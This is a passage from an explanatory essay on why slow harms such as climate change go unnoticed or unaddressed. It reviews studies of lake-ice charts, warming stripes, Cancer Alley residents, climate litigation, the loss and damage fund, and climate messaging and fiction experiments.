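To find out why, the team asked another 398 people whether they saw the pattern shift, and in which year. SciComm Bites reports that 73% of those shown the lake chart saw a shift, compared with 56% of those shown the temperature chart. People shown the lake chart also agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, those who saw a shift rated the impact of climate change higher. Liu and colleagues conclude that yes/no data create an "illusion" of sudden change.

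The lake chart may also have a stronger effect because it shows that the town has lost something people enjoyed, whereas people looking at the temperature chart have to imagine the consequences. The team accepts that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could contribute. A chart of skating days each winter would help separate these explanations, because it would keep the lake but drop the yes/no format.

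We can also learn little about forgetting from these experiments, because both groups saw 80 years of data at once and didn't have to rely on memory. Liu and colleagues present their results as a cognitive basis for the boiling frog effect, but they tested how people read a long record, while Moore and colleagues studied people who had no record in front of them. A person could have a good memory and still misread a chart, or read a chart correctly despite a poor memory.

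The team mainly measured perceived impact and leaves the question of action to future work. It repeated the result in several of its own experiments, and Rachit Dubey, one of Liu's co-authors, told Grist that it was "one of the cleanest effects we've ever seen". But no outside group appears to have replicated it yet.

### How a steady trend becomes a visible loss

Yes/no data can make a steady trend show up as an obvious loss. Suppose a lake freezes over whenever the average winter temperature is below −2°C. Winters average −4°C at first and warm by 0.04°C a year, with individual winters varying around that trend by a standard deviation of 1°C.

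| Year | Average winter temperature | Chance that the lake freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4°C | 98% |
| 25 | −3°C | 84% |
| 50 | −2°C | 50% |
| 75 | −1°C | 16% |
| 100 | 0°C | 2% |

The temperature rises by 1°C every 25 years, but the chance of ice falls by 14 percentage points in the first 25 years and 34 in the second. It falls fastest when the average temperature is close to the point at which the lake freezes, because a small amount of warming then changes the outcome of the most winters. A woman who learned to skate around year 25 could skate on the lake in more than eight winters out of ten, while her grandchild, learning around year 75, could skate there in fewer than two.

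Someone with a five-year memory could still miss this. Even at its steepest, the decline in the chance of ice is only about eight percentage points in five years, and a couple of cold winters would hide that. So a yes/no marker counters a shifting baseline only when someone keeps the record for decades and shows people all of it.

### Whether a yes/no chart is honest

Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an illusion, which raises the question of whether anyone should use such a chart to persuade the public. "We are not hoodwinking people", Dubey told Grist, arguing that both charts show the same trend in different formats. Jennifer Marlon, a researcher at the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, told Grist that yes/no visuals could convey urgency but tend to lose some of the data's complexity and richness.

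Dubey is right that every entry on the lake chart is true, but many participants wrongly saw a sudden break in a gradual trend. The temperature chart can also mislead, because its gentle slope suggests that little has happened to a town that has lost its winter pastime. Dubey argues in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* that the change from a lake that froze to one that did not "captures a threshold". The lake chart therefore shows clearly what residents have lost, though it is a poor guide to how fast the climate warmed. Using it to suggest that the climate itself suddenly changed would be dishonest.

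A communicator can also mislead by choosing a convenient marker. In the made-up region, a deep lake that freezes only below −6°C would have frozen in about 2% of winters at the start, so its chart would show almost no loss. A shallow pond that freezes below 1°C would still freeze in 84% of winters after a century. A campaigner could pick whichever lake changed most, and an opponent could pick the pond. The best protection is to choose the marker before looking at the trend, based on what local people care about, and to print the temperature record beside it. Anyone choosing markers for AI's effect on human influence would face the same temptation.

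Some sudden shifts in lake ice are real. Research reported by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in July 2026 found that ice loss speeds up sharply once average winter temperatures rise above thresholds ranging from −13.7°C to −6.8°C. Above these thresholds, the timing of the ice can become up to 22 times more sensitive to warming. If a lake has crossed its threshold, a viewer who sees a break in its record may be seeing a real change in the ice.

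Another weakness of yes/no markers is that a single cold winter can seem to reverse them. Lake Champlain, on the border of Vermont and New York, used to freeze every winter. It now freezes about once every five years, according to the University of Vermont. Science News' *Cold hard truths on climate change* reports that in 2026 it froze for the first time in seven years. A resident could take that as a sign that the old winters were back, but on a chart covering a century it would be one frozen year among many open ones.

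### What tests of the warming stripes found

The best-known simplified climate chart is the warming stripes, which the climate scientist Ed Hawkins published in 2018. Each year is a vertical band, blue for cool and red for warm, with darker shades for more extreme years. The usual version has no dates or temperatures. Dubey told Grist that the lake study explains why the stripes are so popular, but they could be popular without changing what people think.

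*Know Your Stripes?* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 315 adults in the UK. In the first, some participants saw the blue and red stripes, some saw a yellow and purple version, and some saw no chart. The three groups did not differ significantly in how risky they thought climate change was, how they felt about it, or how much of a government budget they would spend on it.

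Among participants who had never seen the stripes before the study, seeing them made estimates of warming less accurate. Those who saw the stripes estimated, on average, that the world had warmed by 7.5°C since 1850, while those who saw no chart estimated 5.9°C. The real figure is about 1.1°C. The higher estimates did not come with greater concern.

People who saw either set of stripes were also slightly less willing to cut their own emissions or vote for climate policies (5.7 out of 10, compared with 6.2). This result is weak because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and because most of the difference came from the yellow and purple version, which Dawson and colleagues made for the study.

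None of this refutes the lake experiments. The stripes use many shades, so they are not a strict yes/no marker. Dawson and colleagues compared seeing the stripes with seeing no chart, whereas Liu and colleagues compared two charts. The stripes also show global temperature, rather than something tied to a local activity such as skating.

The second experiment supports printing the numbers on the stripes. One version added dates, temperatures and bars whose height varied with the temperature. Of the people who saw it, 52% gave a roughly correct figure for past warming, compared with 26% of those who saw the plain stripes. Participants also rated the labelled version more highly, but those who saw it perceived no more risk from climate change than those who saw the plain one.

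## The view that slow harm is seen but not acted on

Knowing more about a slow harm does not always make people more worried, as the labelled warming stripes showed. The third view starts from such gaps between knowledge and worry. On this view, many people already know about slow harm but fail to stop it because it feels distant, because nobody with authority listens to them, or because they doubt that acting together would change anything.

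### What the residents of Freetown noticed

The geographer Thom Davies (2019), in *Slow violence and toxic geographies*, objects to Nixon's description of slow violence as "out of sight", and asks "out of sight to whom?" He did fieldwork between 2016 and 2018 in Freetown, a small settlement on the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. Former slaves founded it in 1872 on part of a sugar plantation, and about 95% of the people in Freetown and the neighbouring settlements are African American. An 85-mile stretch of the river has 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries, and activists and some residents call the area Cancer Alley.

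One resident, whom Davies calls Daisy, had lived in Freetown for seven decades on land her family had owned since 1878. She kept the deed in a bedside drawer in case a lawsuit against the companies ever succeeded. By the time Davies met her, 118 large storage tanks stood within two miles of her home. She told him that the grass no longer turned as green as it used to, and that at times "the air is so full with gas you can hardly breathe".

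Her neighbours described trees that died slowly, garden plants that germinated in the wrong season, and birds and frogs they no longer saw. Some showed Davies cracks around their doorframes, which they blamed on pile-driving and buried pipelines. Many reported headaches, dizziness or irritated skin, and one said that everyone there knew someone with cancer. Two of the people Davies interviewed learned they had cancer during the research.

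Unlike the residents, Davies had no earlier Freetown to compare with the present one, so he often couldn't see the changes himself. He argues that the slowness of the harm gave residents time to learn about it. This fits the age differences that Soga and Gaston found. The residents also had reason to pay attention, because they had grown their own vegetables for generations.

Residents can notice a change without knowing its cause. The ground in southern Louisiana sinks for several reasons, so pile-driving may not explain every cracked doorframe. Cancer is common everywhere, so local cases may have other causes. Davies accepts that the health effects are contested and that people cannot sense some of the deadliest chemicals. His evidence is strong on the narrower point that residents knew something was wrong without a writer telling them.

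### Why their knowledge did not count

In 2016 the Tulane Environmental Law Clinic, acting for environmental groups and local representatives, told Louisiana's environmental regulator that a proposed methanol plant would disproportionately affect African American residents, contrary to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The plant still received its permits. Residents told Davies that the regulator and the companies frequently ignored their complaints, and that companies had bought out white residents but not black residents.

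Davies concludes that arresting stories of slow violence exist, but that the violence persists "because these stories do not count". He uses the philosopher Gayatri Spivak's term "epistemic violence" for the harm of dismissing what people know. Residents can report memories, smells and sick relatives, while regulators and courts usually want measurements and expert opinion. If officials treat missing measurements as an absence of harm, they can approve the next plant.

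Fieldwork in one settlement is better evidence of what residents notice than of why officials overrule them. A regulator might fully believe the residents and still approve a plant for the jobs. Davies cites an industry estimate that oil and gas employ 16.2% of Louisiana's workforce. Comparing permit disputes in equally poor towns could help show whether officials discount residents' testimony or believe it and approve plants anyway. If towns with their own air measurements win no more often than towns with only testimony, the residents' main problem is a lack of power, and better evidence would not solve it.

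Nixon has a good reply to Davies, since many of his writer-activists come from the places they write about. Wangari Maathai grew up in rural Kenya. Ken Saro-Wiwa belonged to the Ogoni, a people of the Niger Delta whose land and creeks had suffered decades of oil spills and gas flaring. The Ogoni already knew about the oil, and Saro-Wiwa took what they knew to readers and campaigners abroad who could put pressure on Shell and Nigeria's military government. Nixon can therefore say that slow violence is unseen by the people with the power to stop it, and that the writer's job is to make them see it. He also recognises, in his comparison with domestic abuse, that authorities may disbelieve a witness.

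The two men disagree more about the remedy. Nixon hopes that a distant audience will act once it perceives and feels the harm, whereas Davies expects officials to keep discounting the same people however well someone tells their story. Saro-Wiwa's life partly supports both views. Shell stopped producing oil in Ogoniland in 1993 after mass protests, but the pollution stayed, and the government hanged Saro-Wiwa and eight others in November 1995 despite an international outcry.

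### Whether climate change feels far away

Campaigners have long assumed that climate change feels too remote to move most people. Psychologists call this psychological distance. A threat can seem far off in time or place, unlikely to happen, or likely to affect only other people. On this account, a photograph of a stranded polar bear may backfire, because it suggests that climate change is a problem for faraway animals rather than for the viewer.

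Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, tested that assumption with a systematic review of opinion polls, studies of whether people who see climate change as distant do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer. The polls showed that most people think climate change is happening now and close to them. People who saw it as distant did not necessarily do less about it, and making it feel closer did not reliably lead people to do more. Lab Manager quotes the researchers as finding "no consistent evidence" that distance hinders action, because the studies have mixed results.

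How distant people think climate change is could easily be a poor guide to whether they act on it. An engineer in Rotterdam may expect the worst damage to fall on Bangladesh and give up flying for that reason. A herder in Kenya may see climate change as very close, yet have almost no emissions to cut and no access to anyone in government. If a survey includes enough people like these, perceived distance and action will be only weakly correlated.

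The review does not entirely rule out distance as an obstacle. Telling a pollster that climate change is happening now takes no effort, and people may feel close to it in one sense but not in another. The Yale programme's surveys, for example, regularly find that more Americans expect global warming to harm future generations than to harm them personally. Mixed results could also mean that distance matters for some actions but not for others. But campaigners can no longer assume that distance is the main obstacle.

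People may be more wrong about each other than about the climate. Grist reports that Americans greatly underestimate how many of their compatriots support climate policies such as a carbon tax. Van Valkengoed told Grist that the myth of distance may be part of the reason, since people who keep hearing that the public sees climate change as remote will assume that their neighbours do. Someone who thinks almost nobody else cares has little reason to join a campaign, and a politician who thinks so has little reason to propose a law. A campaign that raises alarm without correcting this mistake could leave people worried and still convinced that they are alone. (Experiments on distance and on collective efficacy, the belief that joint action can work, belong to the next part of the story.)

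### Companies that benefit from doubt

Some people hesitate because companies have paid to keep them unsure. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product". A company using this strategy only has to persuade the public and legislators that the safety of its product is still an open question, because they will usually wait for an answer before they act.

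Slow harm suits the strategy well. Decades may pass between smoking and a tumour, and in that time the smoker has also breathed city air and perhaps worked with asbestos. Honest scientists will therefore admit some uncertainty about what caused any single case, and a company can exaggerate that into doubt about whether smoking causes cancer at all. A company whose chemical tank explodes has far less uncertainty to exaggerate.

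Fossil fuel companies used similar methods. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US lobby, drafted a communications plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. The historians Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes later compared what ExxonMobil and its predecessors wrote for different readers between 1977 and 2014. Among documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of the company's paid editorials in *The New York Times* did so, while 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil disputes their method and says they selected documents unfairly.

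Historians can document what companies published far better than they can measure how long it delayed action, because other forces, including the cost of replacing fossil fuels, also slowed progress. The evidence still shows why a striking story may not be enough, since a well-funded opponent will answer it. The answer may be partly right, as it was about the gas in two of the Colorado taps in *Gasland*, and ordinary viewers have few ways to tell a fair correction from a stalling tactic.

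### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians may also neglect prevention because it doesn't win them votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared the results of five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before the vote. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

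They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so their estimates rest on changes within each county. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. On average, about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. Counting later cycles too, they put the present value of the savings at about $15, assuming a 4% annual interest rate and that flood barriers and similar measures lose 6% of their effectiveness a year. This is an average over past projects, and they warn that the next one might return less if the government had already funded the most urgent ones.

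Short terms of office do not seem to explain the pattern, because projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either. Larger projects did no better. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for anyone who wants governments to prevent slow harm, since lower emissions bring millions of people a small benefit but no direct payment.

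Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are so indifferent. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would put relief first. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Support for prevention stayed well ahead after respondents read arguments for both sides. The sample was not random, but they also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

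Both studies could be right, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted and Gilens and colleagues mainly asked what they wanted. Voters can't reward spending they don't know about, and few hear that their county has raised a levee, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage to test this explanation. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise a new levee.

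If voters don't reward prevention because it isn't publicized, Nixon is partly right that visibility matters, though voters fail to see the remedy rather than the harm. A state could test this by mailing announcements of its prevention projects to randomly chosen districts and comparing the governor's vote there with the vote elsewhere. The result would apply only partly to climate change. Floods and storms are sudden, so people can eventually see that a levee held, but protection against gradual harm may never be tested so visibly.

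### What two courts required

Before it can act, a court has to identify someone with a right to complain, a party that owed them a duty, and a link between that party's conduct and the harm. A general sense that something is going wrong is not enough. Two recent climate cases show how judges have adapted these requirements to slow harm.

KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy endangered its members, who face a higher risk of illness and death in heatwaves. Swiss courts declined to examine the substance of the complaint. On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

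Four women who had also applied in their own names lost. To count as a victim, each had to prove that climate change exposed her to harm of high intensity and that she had a pressing need for individual protection. The association only had to show that it was lawfully established, existed to defend people against climate harm, and genuinely represented them, even if no member met the test for a victim. This matters for any dispersed harm, because the total harm can be large even when each person suffers too little to bring a case.

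The association also did not have to prove that Swiss emissions had caused a particular heatwave or that Switzerland could have prevented it alone. It was enough that the government had failed to take reasonable measures with a real prospect of reducing the harm. The judges relied heavily on reports by the UN's climate science panel. They faulted Switzerland for setting no quantified limit on its emissions, such as a carbon budget, and for missing its own 2020 target. Recognising the harm did not bring immediate action, and in June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough to comply.

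The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, took up climate change after a campaign that Pacific law students began in 2019. The students could not request an advisory opinion themselves, so they needed a government to back the idea and then the UN General Assembly to make the request. Vanuatu led the effort, and the Assembly agreed by consensus in March 2023.

On 23 July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that states have a duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to do so, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be acting unlawfully. A country that wants reparation must also show that human-caused climate change is behind the event or trend that harmed it, which scientists can often demonstrate. It must then establish a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between another state's wrongful conduct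 and its own losses, which judges will have to assess case by case. The opinion is not binding and awards no money, but it gives a sinking island a much stronger legal argument.

In both cases scientific evidence did much to persuade the courts, whereas Freetown's residents could not persuade institutions with their own testimony. KlimaSeniorinnen also had Greenpeace's backing and experienced lawyers. These rulings support Davies's point that institutions recognize slow harm mostly through experts, and they suggest that affected people can succeed when they have access to experts.

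### The loss and damage fund in late 2026

Governments took a different route with the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which is meant to help developing countries with harm from both extreme weather and slow-onset events. They agreed to create it at talks in Egypt in 2022. By then, the journalist Sonia Awale writes in *Not the best climate for climate finance*, developing countries had been lobbying for three decades. Under the 2023 agreement that brought the fund into operation, its funding does not involve liability or compensation, so a country can apply without proving whose emissions caused its losses. But because nobody has admitted owing anything, contributions are voluntary.

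They have not given much. In July 2026 the fund had $250 million available and requests for up to $3 billion, according to Eco-Business' *Loss and damage fund faces US$2.8bn gap as first projects move ahead*. The fund had issued its first call for proposals in late 2025.

On 26 August 2026, a catastrophic flood struck Nepal's Trisuli valley. Two Nepali ministers wrote to the fund five days later, and on 22 October its board held an extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million. Jamaica Observer's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) reported that this was the first time the fund had earmarked money for any country. CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) noted that the payment still needed final approval. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) put Nepal's recovery needs at $4.71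 billion, more than 200 times the amount set aside.

The fund's chief executive, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, told Pacific leaders at COP31 in Antalya that it had to go "from being ridiculous to being relevant", according to PINA's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026). Negotiators there made little progress towards that. Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, reports that rich countries wanted to give the fund no new guidance. New Zealand called guidance "premature" until the fund had approved its first requests, which implies that the board had not yet approved any regular applications. The final text, released on 22 November, dropped a draft passage on the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

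Developing countries had also asked for a way for the fund to pay out quickly. An early draft required the board to consider "indicators and triggers" that would release money after an extreme event, but the chairs removed the passage because governments disagreed so widely. Even if it had survived, it would have helped countries hit by a sudden disaster, as Nepal was, more than a Pacific island whose wells are slowly turning salty. Nepal's ministers knew when to write to the fund, but the island's government would have to choose a time because no single event would mark it.

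## Do climate messages and stories change what people do?

The three views imply different results when researchers give people a good climate message and then a chance to act on climate change. If slow harm mainly lacks stories and images, a vivid message should lead people to do more. If people have mainly stopped noticing the change, a message should help only when it reminds them how things used to be. If people already see the harm but doubt they can stop it, a message could leave them more convinced and more worried without changing what they do, unless it also changes their minds about what people can achieve together.

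Two very large experiments and several smaller ones on fiction address this question. Most measured what people said straight after reading. Only some measured anything that required effort or money, and very few followed up later.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Climate messages used to be hard to compare because each research team tested its own idea on different people with a different measure of success. A megastudy avoids this problem by testing many interventions in one experiment with the same outcome measures. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran one with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They asked researchers around the world for ideas, received 36 proposals and chose 11 that people could complete online in about five minutes.

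In one intervention, meant to reduce psychological distance, participants read about two recent disasters in their own region, then wrote about how climate change would affect their family and community. Others wrote a letter for a small child they knew to find as an adult in 2055, describing what they had done to protect the planet. Others read in a "doom and gloom" text that they were "barely scratching the surface" if they worried mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas. The control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

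Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they could have real trees planted by doing a dull task, searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each finished page paid for one tree, up to eight, and people could stop whenever they liked.

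| Outcome | Most effective message | Change from control group (94% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Reducing psychological distance | +2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Support for climate policy | Letter to a future child | +2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2) |
| Willingness to share the fact | Frightening facts | +12.1 points (9.8 to 14.6) |
| Trees planted | None beat the control group | No increase |

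The largest gain was in sharing a post, the easiest action, which takes only a few seconds. The measure recorded only whether people said they were willing to share. Most participants already believed the problem was real. Belief averaged 85.7 out of 100 and policy support 72.2, so both had less room to rise.

### Why nobody planted more trees

Several messages reduced tree planting, including the frightening facts, the letter, the attempt to reduce psychological distance, and an appeal to work together with fellow citizens.

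The messages that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest to complete, which may partly explain the reduction. Someone who has set aside 15 minutes for a survey and spends five of them on a letter has less time left for trees. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each person spent on the message, five of the interventions appeared to increase planting, including a simple statement that 99% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Some of the negative effects remained.

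This adjustment was exploratory. The researchers assigned the messages at random, but people chose how long to spend on them. Someone who reads slowly and carefully may also be more likely to finish a tedious task, so a comparison of people who spent equal time loses the protection of randomisation. The result is a good reason to test messages of equal length, but it doesn't establish that the five messages work.

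The task also had a maximum of eight pages, which 53.1% of people in the control group completed. No message could have led people like them to contribute more trees. The lack of an increase is therefore weaker evidence against the messages than it seems, though the limit can't explain a decrease.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People who have just read how vast the problem is may feel that planting eight trees is pointless, or they may feel they have already done enough by supporting climate policies a few minutes earlier. The second explanation fits the data poorly, because people who supported policy more strongly also planted more trees, whichever message they had seen.

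The result may also be partly specific to the number-searching task. Participants in six of the countries then did a different task that measured how much effort they would make for the climate. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports that reducing psychological distance made people more willing to exert themselves on this task. Messages can sometimes affect effort, then, but nobody can yet predict when they will. In a linked exercise, neither behavioural scientists nor the general public could accurately forecast how the messages would affect tree planting in the United States.

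### Who the frightening message put off

Averages can hide that a message helps with one audience and hurts with another. The frightening facts reduced support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was up to about 65 out of 100, but they made even sceptics more willing to share a climate post. The appeal to work together cut willingness to share by as much as 12 percentage points among the most doubtful people, those below about 15. The letter to a future child was the safest choice for raising policy support, because it worked at nearly every level of belief.

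Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated people's initial beliefs instead of asking about them before showing a message. They took the belief each person stated afterwards and subtracted the message's average effect. The effects were small, so the correction was too. But average belief in the sample was so high that there were few strong sceptics, and the estimates for them depend more heavily on the statistical model.

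If the backfire is real, a campaign could easily miss it. An organisation that judges its posts by how often people share them would consider the frightening one very successful, even if it made undecided readers like climate policy less.

### Seventeen messages about advocacy

Most emissions depend on what governments and companies do, so planting a few trees is an odd test of climate action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether messages could get people to put pressure on others. The study recruited 31,324 US residents and compared 17 interventions with a control group that watched a video about tying knots.

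The team grouped the outcomes into three kinds of advocacy. Public advocacy covered signing up for a climate newsletter, sharing a video, and promising to start a conversation or attend a march. Political advocacy covered petitions, letters to representatives and promises to support climate-friendly politicians. Financial advocacy covered donations and promises to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuel projects.

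The most consistently effective message appealed to both collective efficacy and the emotional rewards of taking part. It described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for the climate measures in the Inflation Reduction Act, and how acting could make people happier and bring them closer to others. It also included a prompt to write about such experiences. The message raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6.

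These are points on a combined index, not the share of participants who took action. The effects were 0.30 and 0.16 standard deviations. The larger effect means that a random member of the efficacy group would score higher on public advocacy than a random member of the control group about 58% of the time.

An appeal to keep America's natural wonders "pure, pristine, and sacred" did about as well, raising financial advocacy by 6 points. It also worked on Republicans, who barely responded to most of the other messages. Stressing the economic and health benefits of climate policy and reminding Americans of their country's responsibility for past emissions are both popular approaches, but neither had a detectable effect on advocacy.

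Goldwert and colleagues ran follow-up studies to find out which half of the most effective message mattered. The message seems to have worked mostly by increasing efficacy beliefs, but neither half alone was as effective as the two together. Messages that paired efficacy with threat and injustice were less effective, as were those that explained how individual actions add up but left out the emotional appeal.

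### Promises, letters and donations

People promise more than they do. In the control group, 65% to 79% of participants made each promise, such as to attend a march or move their savings. Only 41% wrote to their representative, 22% reported signing up for a newsletter and 19% reported signing a petition. Any index that combines promises with actions will partly measure how willing people are to say yes.

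Goldwert and colleagues therefore looked separately at two outcomes that did not rely on self-reports. One was writing a letter to a representative, which the researchers then delivered. The other was dividing money between oneself and environmental organisations, although the research team provided the money.

Other messages did better than the efficacy message on both letter writing and donations. Presenting climate action as a patriotic defence of the American way of life raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, which means the share of people who wrote one rose from 41% to about 47%. The appeal to purity did best on donations, which rose by 7% of the maximum amount. These analyses were exploratory, and the best of 17 results will usually look somewhat better than it is, because luck affects which one comes first. Still, six more letters per hundred people is a useful gain when the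 message costs almost nothing to send.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), another large American experiment, tested the ten strategies that other researchers cite most often. Several shifted attitudes by a few percentage points, but none increased donations. ScienceUpFirst's short summary of the work, published under the same title, lists the purity of American land among the most persuasive themes. In Goldwert and colleagues' experiment, a similar appeal did raise donations, possibly because people had to write about why nature should stay pure, which demands more thought than reading a short text.

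Many other studies measure intentions but not behavior. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, for example, found the letter to a future generation broadly effective across its main outcomes, but those outcomes were people's intentions to act and how much good they thought acting would do.

### What the two-week follow-up could show

Goldwert and colleagues invited everyone back two weeks later and found no difference between any of the groups and the control group. Only 8,161 people replied, about a quarter of the original sample, so this result may not mean that the effects had vanished.

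Spread evenly over 18 groups, that is roughly 450 people in each. A comparison between two groups of that size would very probably detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, but would probably miss one of 0.10. So the efficacy message's effect on public advocacy probably did not last at full strength, at least among those who came back, but a third of it could have remained undetected. Those who came back were also younger, with an average age of 39 compared with 48 in the original sample, and older participants may have forgotten more than they did, or less.

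Other evidence suggests that the effects of climate messages fade. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* notes that most studies have measured only immediate effects, and that studies with later follow-ups increasingly find that the effects decay rapidly.

How long people stay inspired matters less for a single action, such as writing to a senator, which they can finish before the feeling fades. But cutting emissions takes decades of votes and pressure, so people would have to stay motivated or keep hearing new messages.

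### Short stories and their effect after a month

Stories might have a longer-lasting effect than leaflets, because people remember characters better than statistics. Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) ran the first experiment on whether climate fiction changes its readers, reported in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*. They chose Americans who were worried or undecided about climate change, leaving out the most alarmed and the most dismissive, and randomly assigned them to read one of three short stories.

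Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter" takes place in a future American West ruined by drought. Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment" is a realist story set in the present about people avoiding the subject of climate change. The control group read a David Foster Wallace story unrelated to climate change.

Both climate stories made readers more worried, more likely to see climate change as a priority, and more likely to expect that it would harm them personally. The effects were small to medium and about the same for both stories. Simpson's story had these effects without depicting a ruined landscape, which is encouraging for anyone writing about slow harm. Readers who felt absorbed in a story or identified with its characters tended to change their minds more, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*.

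When the researchers contacted the same people a month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant. The experiment measured only beliefs and attitudes, so it doesn't show whether anyone acted in the meantime.

Schneider-Mayerson, in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference*, replies that the effect of a single short story is probably a lower limit on the effect of climate fiction. Most fiction readers read novels, which take much longer, and they also come across climate change in films, songs and the news. Repetition can make a message last when the effect of one exposure would fade. This argument favors producing a constant stream of climate stories and not expecting much from any one.

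The reply is plausible, and a study of advertising gives it some support. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* tracked people for up to 229 days after the launch of several climate campaigns. In one, people in the target group were still 2.25 times as likely as others to hold accurate beliefs about the speed of climate change, and in another they were 3.5 times as likely to support investment in green energy. A third showed no effect, perhaps because the question was badly worded. These were quasi-experiments, which give weaker evidence than randomised ones, and they measured opinions rather than behaviour. But they show that effects don't always fade within a month.

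Repetition also has to reach people who are not already concerned. *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018), an earlier survey of 161 American readers of climate novels, found that 72.3% were concerned about climate change, compared with 57.4% of a random sample from the same online platform. Reading the novels may have caused some of that concern, but the readers were also younger and more liberal than average, which suggests that many were concerned beforehand. A constant stream of climate novels could therefore keep reminding the same people.

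Some readers were moved but did not know what to do next. A teacher in Texas said that Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her values and priorities, and that "we started using recyclable shopping bags". Others drew a lesson the author did not intend. Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife* portrays climate migrants sympathetically, but it left a cashier in Pennsylvania, who described himself as very liberal, afraid of what people without water might do to him.

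### Whether hope works better than fear

Many communicators believe that fear gets attention but paralyses people unless they also feel some hope. Cameron Brick, a psychologist who worked on both megastudies, told the journalist Emma Pattee in Lit Hub that terrifying people without giving them a sense of a remedy could "do a lot of harm potentially", because anxious people want to disconnect.

Malecki, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2024), in *The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction*, tested how hope and fear in climate fiction affect readers, with 2,268 people in India and the United States. Participants read frightening fiction, hopeful fiction or a mixture of the two, and the study used Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*. Before the results came in, Malecki predicted in *The impact of Dystopian and Utopian Climate Fiction on Emotions and Attitudes*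 that the mixture would make people more willing to act, and that fear or hope alone would make them less willing.

The prediction failed. American readers of the frightening fiction had stronger intentions to act than readers of the mixed fiction. In India, the mixed fiction raised both hope and fear, and people who felt more of these emotions were more inclined to act. This indirect effect is weaker evidence than an overall increase in intentions to act would be. Mongabay India's *How hope and fear in climate fiction impact climate action intentions* (2025) nevertheless presented mixed fiction as possibly the most effective kind, and quoted Jagadish Thaker, one of the researchers, saying that fear is "good for attention, not for action". The American results do not support his claim, though they concern intentions rather than action.

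A hopeful story did better in a British experiment on donations. In *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, Shreedhar, Sabherwal and Maldonado (2024) gave some of their 1,085 adult participants a story about a day in the life of George, who eats a vegan lunch and signs a petition asking his employer to reach net-zero emissions. These participants read the story, heard it or watched it as an animation. Others read a factual text about climate change, or a story in which George did nothing for the environment. Everyone could then donate part of the £1 they had earned, though the researchers paid out for only five people, chosen at random, and multiplied their sums by twenty.

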